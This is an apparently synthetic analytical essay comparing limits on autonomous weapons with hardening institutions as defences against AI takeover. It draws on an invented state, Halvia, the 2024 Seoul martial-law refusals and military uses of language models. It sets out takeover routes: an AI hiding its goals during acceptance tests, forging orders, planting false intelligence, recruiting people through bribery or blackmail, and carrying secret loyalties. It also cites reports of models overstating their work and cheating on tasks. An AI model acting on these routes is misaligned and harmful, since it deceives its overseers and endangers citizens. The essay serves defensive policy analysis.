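# Hardening human institutions or restricting autonomous weapons as defences against AI takeover

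## What are the two routes to takeover, and what is each defence meant to stop?

Anyone who rules a country, or tries to seize one, depends on the obedience of many other people, such as soldiers, police officers and the clerks who pay them. An artificial intelligence (AI) trying to take control of a state could either control machines that do the soldiers' work or get the soldiers to work for it. Governments can defend against the first route by limiting how much of their armed force they hand over to machines, and against the second by making their orders and decisions harder to fake or manipulate. Money and attention spent on one defence are not available for the other.

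### Why rulers need helpers

The observation about obedience is old. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, Étienne de la Boétie described tyranny as a pyramid. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand hold offices under the six hundred. Below them are multitudes who each gain something small. Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers depend on opinion alone. An emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler can use an army to frighten the population, but usually has no second army with which to frighten the soldiers.

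Machines could change this, as people saw long before anyone could build them. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would displace human ones "within a very few years". The date was wrong, but Arendt's reasoning does not depend on it. In a later passage, quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could free a ruler from needing anyone. Roger Berkowitz's commentary in the Center's piece adds that somebody still has to build, program and maintain the machines. But a programmer or an electrician can justify that work to themselves far more easily than a soldier can justify shooting dissenters.

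### Takeover, misalignment and coups

Arendt had a human tyrant in mind, but in an *AI takeover*, an AI system gains lasting control over a state or the world against the will of the people in it. Much of the literature uses the broader phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, defines this as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes between an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, and a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control weakens. Takeover is an active loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that most discussions of losing control are about takeover by a capable, misaligned AI, and that people who use the phrase often don't define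 "control".

A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anybody writing a bad goal into the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This error is harmless in a game, but the same kind of error could be dangerous in a system that can make long plans in the real world. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the argument that staying in operation and acquiring resources will probably help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that is, so a system with a mistaken goal may resist correction.

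In an *AI-enabled coup*, a person or small group seizes power with the help of AI that serves them, whereas in an AI takeover the AI itself ends up in charge. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the main study of the subject, identifies three developments that would make such coups easier. Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could give AI systems a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. A handful of people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

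The two dangers have much the same structure. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a post introducing the Forethought study, describes each in three steps. First, humanity develops superhuman AI. Then either the AI is misaligned and seeks power, or a small group controls it. Finally the AI seizes power, for itself in the first case and for the group in the second. The main difference is in the middle step, and a defence against the last step can work regardless of what happened in the middle one. If one AI system commands most of an army, the parliament is in danger whether the system is secretly loyal to a company's chief executive or secretly pursuing a goal that emerged in training. Forged orders are also dangerous whether they benefit a person or an AI.

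Some defences also apply to the middle step. An audit that searches a model for concealed aims might find either a secret loyalty or an accidental misalignment, and the post lists such audits, monitoring and protection against insiders among the measures that help with both.

A coup can also turn into an AI takeover. Forethought considers a plotter who uses an AI without realising that it is misaligned. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI takes power for itself. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* describe a case that is harder to classify as a coup or a takeover, in which the AI keeps the human leader as a figurehead because foreign governments prefer dealing with a person. The same discussion includes a warning that some measures against coups could make takeover more likely, so each measure has to be checked for its effect on both dangers.

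### The two routes

Both ways of getting armed force appear in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older essay arguing that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower them. It starts from a rough estimate that whoever trains the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the United States armed forces, including reserves. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, such an AI would have plenty of planners, analysts and propagandists, but it would lack physical bodies.

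An invented country, Halvia, illustrates the difference between the routes. It is a republic with a president, an elected parliament and an army of thirty thousand. Its orders travel down a *chain of command*, the fixed line of authority from the president through the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, then rank by rank to the soldier who acts. Each person in the line answers to the one above, but can also ask questions, stall or refuse.

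On the *replacement route*, the AI controls weapons and robots that can do soldiers' work. Suppose that Halvia, nervous about a larger neighbour, has replaced the garrison of its capital with four thousand armed robots and drones under a single AI system. The system passed its acceptance tests because its behaviour in them didn't reveal its actual goals. One night the machines stop responding to the general staff, close the bridges, and occupy the parliament and the television station. Most of the army is still human, but it is two hundred kilometres away and its radios are dead. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a state could be exposed long before it had automated its whole army. The AI also doesn't have to be the one the army installed, since an outside system might hack the robots or secretly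 build its own force.

On the *manipulation route*, the AI gets human forces or officials to act for it, by deception, persuasion or payment. This time Halvia's garrison is human, and the AI only drafts intelligence summaries and passes messages for the defence ministry. Over several weeks it adds false reports of a plot among members of parliament. Then it sends the garrison commander an order, in the minister's name and usual phrasing, to secure the parliament building and detain forty deputies. The soldiers go in believing that they are defending the constitution, and no one in the chain of command knowingly betrays it. The frightened president signs the emergency decrees the AI drafts, and keeps signing them.

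Besides deception, Cold Takes mentions blackmail and sincere offers of better treatment once the AI is in charge. The essay predicts that an AI would mix these methods. For instance, it might hide its activities long enough to recruit a few people, then use them to gain leverage over officials who control military resources. The two routes can also combine in Halvia, where the ministry's AI might spend its first year writing very persuasive papers in favour of buying robots.

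### The two defences

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for an active loss of control: the AI has the necessary capabilities, it is disposed to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, addresses the second condition. Limiting military automation and hardening institutions both address the third, by restricting what an AI can reach and what its outputs can trigger. They could therefore still help if alignment had failed and nobody had noticed.

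*Military automation* is the replacement of human personnel by machines and software anywhere in a force, including in staff work. Limits on it could be set by a treaty, a national law, or a purchasing rule that caps the share of a force under any one system. These limits are meant to close the replacement route by leaving enough armed force in human hands that no AI could seize the state without people's cooperation. If Halvia keeps a human garrison, for example, an AI would need willing soldiers to seize the parliament building.

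The best-known proposals deal with a narrower category, *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses a definition of this kind and points out that the person who activates such a weapon cannot know in advance exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. The Pentagon uses a similar definition and distinguishes these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

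Actual weapons fit the categories less neatly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of full autonomy. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, but their users have left the decision to strike to a human operator. A weapon's category depends on policy as well as engineering, and policy can change quickly. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, already acknowledges that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

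The definition sorts weapons by a feature that is only part of the takeover problem. A Harpy picks its own targets, but it cannot hold a bridge or guard a prisoner. The worry about the replacement route is that one controller could command large numbers of machines that can do such things. Most of those machines would count as autonomous weapons if they were armed and acted without human direction, but many autonomous weapons cannot do those jobs.

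*Hardening* means changing channels, checks and procedures to make an institution harder to deceive or misuse. It is meant to close the manipulation route. It includes *authentication*, which is proof that an order or message comes from the person it names and that nobody has altered it, and *multi-party authorisation*, a rule that an action needs the separate consent of two or more people. Procedures can also counter *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In Halvia, the garrison commander would check the order's digital signature, which the AI could not produce. A second official would have to agree before troops entered the parliament, and an analyst would look for a human source behind the reports of a plot.

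Each defence does little against the route the other is meant to stop. A signature check is no use against robots whose controlling system has stopped following orders, and an AI could still send a forged message to a human commander if such robots were banned. How to divide effort between the two defences therefore depends on which route an AI would find easier, and how soon.

### Two debates that grew up apart

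Most people campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons argue from international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and restrain how armies fight, and are not thinking about takeover. Before a treaty conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. One of its officials spoke of "existential dangers", but the dangers listed in the statement are those of war and policing. The ICRC likewise bases its call for binding rules on harm to civilians and combatants, the risk of escalation, and the difficulty of complying with the law.

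Writers on takeover have concentrated on the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates capabilities that could matter for loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication. The table does not include command of weapons, though it is not presented as complete. This separation from humanitarian law affects which questions people ask about weapons. A humanitarian lawyer asks whether a drone can tell a combatant from a farmer. Even perfect accuracy on that test would not reassure someone worried about takeover, who would want to know how many drones the same software controls.

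The two discussions have begun to overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists soldiers' ability to refuse unethical orders as one of the safeguards that full automation would remove. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and suggests that each country might have reason to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. A country could insist on this without trusting the enemy's officers, as long as it judged that weapons without human control would be worse.

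Some scholars doubt that takeover is plausible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, has called the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes other sceptics, who expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch it in time. Anyone who agrees with them would have to judge weapons limits and secure orders on benefits other than preventing takeover.

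## How would armed robots and drones change what an AI needs from people?

Controlling armed machines makes it easier to seize power only where soldiers would stand in the way, and often they haven't. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each one the plotters found enough people to carry it out. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer considering a plot therefore has to assume that few others would join.

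### The refusals in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law during a standoff with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. The constitution let the Assembly cancel the decree by a vote, so to make martial law last, Yoon needed soldiers and police to keep lawmakers out of the building or remove them.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that the army's helicopters needed clearance to cross the airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused the first request at 22:46, because nobody would say clearly what the flight was for, and refused three times in all. This delayed the helicopters by forty minutes, and they reached the Assembly at 23:40. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.

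Military lawyers objected too. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues told him it would be unlawful. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other corps did. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly as instructed, but didn't help arrest lawmakers or trace the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he had received. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored Yoon's telephoned order to help with the arrests. The soldiers who entered the Assembly building broke windows and furniture, but fired no shots at citizens.

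Some of these accounts come from officers with reasons to present themselves well. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said three days later that he had been ordered to drag the lawmakers out. According to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024), he called the order clearly illegal and said he had not relayed it. In Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), Kwak attributed the order to the defence minister. Two months later he told the Assembly that it had come from Yoon over a secret phone line (The Korea Times, 2025), and the former minister denied the accusation. One of Kwak's own brigade commanders contradicted him. In Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, the commander recalls Kwak calling shortly before 1 a.m. to pass on the president's instruction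 to break down the door and, if necessary, cut the power. If that is right, the order got further down the chain of command than Kwak admitted, and the troops still didn't carry it out.

Refusal mostly gave other people time to act. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes thousands of civilians blocking military vehicles and helping lawmakers over the walls. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn. The vote alone might not have been enough. *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. The difference in 2024 was that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly or not at all.

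They also had to consider the risk of prison, which would not deter a robot. Kwak said that anyone who dragged out lawmakers would later have to answer for it in court, and courts have since proved him right. The general whom Yoon made martial law commander received ten years in prison. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal ruling.

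But a month after martial law failed, armed men did obey Yoon. The Assembly had already impeached him when investigators came to his residence with an arrest warrant on 3 January 2025, and about two hundred presidential security personnel kept them out. The investigators succeeded only on their second attempt, on 15 January. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that this use of the security forces was among the crimes for which Yoon is now serving a final seven-year sentence. Soldiers' refusal is a real check, but it depends on which soldiers a leader asks, and bodyguards whose whole job is to protect that leader are unlikely to refuse.

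### An army whose loyalty is a design choice

Some fear that armed robots could give a leader an army that serves as a personal bodyguard. Forethought's study starts from the pressure to replace soldiers. Armies are cautious about automation, but they also watch their rivals, and Forethought expects millions of AI researchers to improve weapons so fast that a cautious army would fall behind. In a war scare, officials might decide that deploying badly tested robots was less risky than falling behind.

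Somebody then has to decide whom the robots obey. A commander has to earn the allegiance of human troops and can lose it, but whether robots obey a commander depends on how their developers trained them. Forethought uses the term *singular loyalty* for the dangerous outcome, in which the machines obey one person or a small group. A head of state can ask for this without looking like a plotter, since he or she is often the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of the study's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, and a president may discover this later even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots were bought.

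From then on, the president no longer needs to persuade anyone. Citizens could still strike, but a strike is a weaker threat when machines can do the strikers' jobs. The president could even replace the supporters who helped with the coup.

The Seoul case suggests that armed robots alone would not remove every human check. Most of the people who obstructed Yoon had non-combat roles, such as controlling airspace, giving legal advice or running a police force. If robots had gone to the Assembly in place of the special forces, Colonel Kim could still have refused to let their helicopters through. An army that automated only its infantry would keep many of these checks, but it would lose them if software also cleared the flights and reviewed the orders. Military staffs are already starting to use AI.

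Forethought wants military AI to follow the law and sometimes to refuse orders even when a leader insists they are legal. Existing systems only follow instructions and leave legality to a human operator, and commanders may not want a machine that overrules them. Legality can also be hard to judge. Yoon was the lawful president, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that his decree had no legal basis. But Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters without having to settle that question. He asked what the flight was for and withheld clearance when he got no clear answer, and a machine could follow a similar rule.

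Giving robots more discretion than this is risky if the danger is the AI itself, because robots that may overrule military commanders on legal grounds could also do so when those grounds are mistaken or invented.

### From a human usurper to a misaligned AI

Most of the argument still applies if an AI replaces the president, because a force without soldiers has nobody to refuse orders, whoever controls it. The main difference is that no constitution makes an AI commander-in-chief, so it would have to get control of the machines some other way.

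One way is for the AI to be built into the robots from the start, like the system that ran the robot garrison in Halvia. Forethought describes how a closely related threat, secret loyalty, might spread. In its scenario, a company's chief executive replaces the research staff with AI systems that obey without question, and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation does the same to the next, until one is installed in military robots. The army may test the robots carefully, but the tampering happened years before it ordered them, and the company might be the only organisation with the skill to find it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become much harder to detect.

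A misaligned AI that did a company's research could pass on its own goal in the same way, with no chief executive involved. This might be harder to catch. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's training data, training code and the history of changes to that code, because planting a loyalty may require specific techniques that show up in those records, but a goal that emerged by accident would not need any suspicious code.

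An AI could also seize a fleet from outside by hacking it. Armies are vulnerable to hacking today, but breaking into their networks doesn't give an intruder a force that can occupy a city. It could if enough autonomous robots were on duty. The intruder wouldn't need to control every robot, since it could disable some and use the rest. The number of different designs the army uses matters most, because machines that share software also share its flaws. If one AI developer were far ahead of the others, its systems might design most of a country's military robots and, in a rush, reuse the same components throughout. Singular loyalty would increase this risk, because an AI that could pass as the one person every robot obeys would command them all.

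### How far automation has gone

All this assumes large numbers of machines that can do soldiers' work without anyone steering them. Armies don't have these yet, but the United States is trying to buy drones on a new scale. In late 2025 the Pentagon closed Replicator, a struggling programme to field cheap drones in bulk, and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

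The change is somewhat smaller than it looks from this figure. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that nearly all of the money would cover "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, so the budget line for a small testing office would expand to fund a much wider field.

Congress had not approved the money by early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports $1 billion for the group in the House committee's bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion in the Senate's. The administration had planned to fund much of its defence request through a separate $350 billion package, but on 5 December its budget director acknowledged that this was probably a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Reuters' *US defence chief presses for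 massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still urging Congress that day to grant the full $1.5 trillion defence budget. The Senate committee's bill provides $202.9 billion for service members' pay and benefits, compared with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

The Pentagon is reorganising as well as buying. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would speed up the adoption of robotic weapons in all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the target date and notes that the plan includes new military careers in autonomous warfare. A memo of 30 November set the next deadlines, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists:

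- by 4 December, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers;
- by 31 December, consult Congress about the command's powers;
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander.

A Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But support in Congress is shaky, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

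A new headquarters doesn't by itself remove anyone who could refuse an order. Its commander, staff and robotics specialists will all be people. The equipment is also far from a robot garrison. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that American forces in and around the Middle East received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. A one-way drone destroys itself when it hits its target, so, like a Harpy, it can't hold a parliament building. The report also says that the Pentagon is building its drone forces on "modular software baselines". This may be the report's most relevant detail for takeover, because it could mean that many different machines run much of the same code.

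Hegseth presented the new command partly as a lesson from Ukraine, where both armies fight with drones. Each side tries to jam the radio links that the other's pilots steer through, so both have a strong incentive to build drones that can finish a mission without a pilot. But Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that drones able to operate with little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise. Drone warfare in Ukraine still depends heavily on people who could refuse to fly the drones.

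### The people who keep the machines running

Even if the pilots became unnecessary, people would still have to build, fuel, repair and transport the robots, and these people could refuse too. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long an AI would need them in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough mines, power plants, chip factories and robots to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance in the first twenty and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

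Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mainly their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee points to their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body works for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee also doubts that working prototypes spread quickly. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown since, but they are still not everywhere.

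An AI may also need people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out much of the rest by trial and error.

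Lee's objections are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon be able to survive without people, but a takeover doesn't require that. Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a late milestone that matters mainly for whether AI could drive humanity extinct, and suggests that weaker milestones will matter more for policy. One of these is an AI that directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they wouldn't tolerate it.

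Whether their refusal would stop an AI depends on how quickly it took effect. Yoon's attempt was over in six hours. Even robots that broke down every week could occupy a capital using the fuel and spare parts already in their depots, long before a mechanics' strike affected them. To stay in power, the AI would need the mechanics back at work, and it could threaten them with a second army, which Hume's emperor did not have. But frightened technicians can work badly on purpose, and Lee stresses that the necessary jobs are scattered around the world, down to the person who has to be at a particular mine in Chile. A small country like Halvia would probably import its spare parts, and foreign suppliers could stop sending them. Physical dependence on people is therefore a weak defence against an AI seizing the capital, but a better one against it holding the capital permanently.

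That defence would also disappear if AIs ran the factories. Forethought describes a company whose AI systems have replaced its whole workforce and whose robots then manufacture an army of tiny drones. One participant in the discussion of Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, similarly imagined AIs capable of running all the research and manufacturing for a robot army far stronger than any military of early 2026. In the post, Greenblatt describes AI models that oversold their work, played down problems and sometimes cheated on difficult tasks, and he warns that much stronger versions of this drive to look successful could end in takeover.

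A critic answered that AIs this sloppy could never equip an army. Military procurement is full of tasks whose results are hard to check, other parties would try to swindle the buyer, and a system that cared mostly about appearances would end up with weapons that didn't work. This describes the models in the post fairly, but may not apply to later ones. Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the specific problems would shrink greatly within a year. The critic's opponent also pointed out that an AI can do careless work because it can't do better or because it is aiming at something else, and the second kind could do excellent work on an army it wanted. The AIs would still have to cooperate with one another. The opponent suggested that developers might be able to reward some AIs for reporting the rest, but that the informers might raise so many false alarms that nobody could tell which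 to believe.

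## How could an AI use human soldiers who do not know they serve it?

Soldiers will refuse an order only if they see something wrong with it. The officers who obstructed Yoon knew who was giving the orders and had a fair idea what they were for. An AI using manipulation would try to hide the source of its orders, their purpose, or both, so that soldiers would obey as usual. It could forge orders, feed a real commander false information, win over a leader across months or years, or recruit people who know what they are helping. These methods differ in how many people the AI has to fool, and for how long.

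### Forged orders

To forge an order, the AI needs to send a message through a channel that soldiers trust and make it sound like their superior. In Halvia, the garrison commander has to believe that the order came from the minister, and so does anyone he consults before moving his troops. The deception may need to last only a few hours, until the soldiers have done the job. But the minister could telephone the commander during that time, or see the troops on television and call to stop them. An AI that controlled the ministry's communications could delay that call, though an experienced officer would worry if the ministry went silent in a crisis.

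Even a convincing forgery can fail, because officers sometimes question genuine orders too. Colonel Kim held up an unexplained helicopter flight even though the orders came from Yoon, so a perfect imitation of Yoon would have met the same delay. Forgery therefore works best for orders that look routine, unlike an order to arrest forty deputies. Authentication is meant to stop forged orders and helps much less against the other methods.

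### False information

If the AI deceives the commander instead, the order is genuine and any signature on it is valid. The AI must influence what the commander reads and fool both the commander and the analysts who check the reports. The lie must last until the commander decides, which could take days or weeks, and preferably until the troops are too committed to turn back. The deception is most likely to fail where somebody has a separate source of information, such as another agency, an ally or a person on the spot.

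An American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates how far a false entry can travel even when nobody planted it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that the building had once belonged to a military base next door. Somebody fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The article also sets out the normal planning process:

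1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff compile possible targets and a list of places not to strike.
3. A specialist matches weapons to targets.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders.

The mistake went uncorrected, and more than 170 people died, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether AI played a part and that officials thought human error more likely. But the people at the later steps evidently trusted the database, and they would have trusted a planted entry just as much.

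An AI could more easily deceive soldiers who strike from a distance, because a missile crew cannot see that its target is a school. Soldiers sent into a parliament to arrest deputies would be harder to deceive, because they can see whom they are arresting and the deputies can argue with them.

### Persuading a leader

Persuading a leader requires the AI to fool fewer people, but for much longer. It would need regular access to a president, minister or general, a good understanding of what that person wants, and a record of useful advice. The leader only has to misjudge the AI's goals, and can be right about everything else. Soldiers who then obey the leader are not deceived about who gave the order, and most would have no reason to think about the AI.

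The misjudgement might have to last for years. In that time, other advisers may grow suspicious or the leader may lose an election, and the AI would have to start again with somebody else. The AI also gets only as much obedience as the leader can command, so if an AI had talked Yoon into martial law, the same colonels would have stood in the way.

### Open recruitment

If recruits know they are working for an AI, it has to hide this from everyone else. It would also need something to offer the recruits or threaten them with. Cold Takes suggests that an AI could give its allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and have them rent servers and buy property. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not notice anything odd.

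The AI would have to keep its recruiting secret until the police were no longer a threat to it, and anyone it approached could report it. Recruits would also have reason to doubt its promises, since no court would enforce them. Recruiting a whole garrison this way would be much harder to hide than recruiting a few well-placed people, who could make the other methods work. For example, a forged order is much more convincing if a human officer confirms it by telephone.

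### AI inside military staffs

An AI that works for a military staff already has access to the military's network, so it would not have to break in to forge an order or plant a report, as an outsider would. The staff are the officers who collect information for a commander, work out the options and write the orders. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* argues for handing much of this work to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. The agents would merge intelligence from many sources, model threats and draft plans, while a smaller team of people supervised them.

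The article's author, a US Army reserve officer, led a think-tank team that tested designs for such a staff in scenarios like a war over Taiwan. The best design kept people and agents in constant exchange, revising the plan as events changed. But the author warns that many untrained users rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves. Shrinking the staff adds to the problem because it leaves fewer officers who might notice that a summary doesn't match the reports behind it.

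American forces already use language models in military work, though outsiders know little about what the models do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company could not technically enforce them or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government's version of Claude included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

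The evidence that the US military used Claude in Venezuela comes mostly from the press, and what the model did there remains unknown. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The military had reportedly gained access through the data company Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it. Anthropic later placed media reports about the operation in a court record, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An appeals court order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), mentions only that the Pentagon used Claude "in connection with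 various military operations".

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), and Klare gives a White House figure of more than 13,000 in 38 days. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, proposes targets and matches them with weapons.

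Klare writes that merging Claude with Maven gave commanders a system that could generate lists of targets ranked by importance, but Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helped Maven's other components work together and did not itself recommend targets. Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) mentions reports that the military also used Claude to prepare an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

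A senior Pentagon official said that the military had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" without naming any and said that humans would always make the final decisions, DefenseScoop reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026).

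These accounts contain no sign that a model deceived an officer. But they describe language models in positions where deception would be useful, since even an interface affects what a commander sees first. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 90 seconds. Many officers would share the review, but none would have long to check what the screen shows. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that human approval could become "a mere formality".

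The Pentagon has since ordered Claude out of its systems because Anthropic refused to lift its two restrictions. An appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Other companies' models are replacing Claude, so staff officers will keep working through this kind of software. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which also means that its replacements are no easier to inspect.

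*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The model produced a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to the model, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Officers don't always defer, though. In another exercise that month, students facing a Chinese cyberattack settled on a much less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

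Better models make fewer such mistakes, but this gives officers more reason to trust them. The US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes an experiment called DASH 3, in which the best AI systems produced plans in under a minute and 97 per cent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

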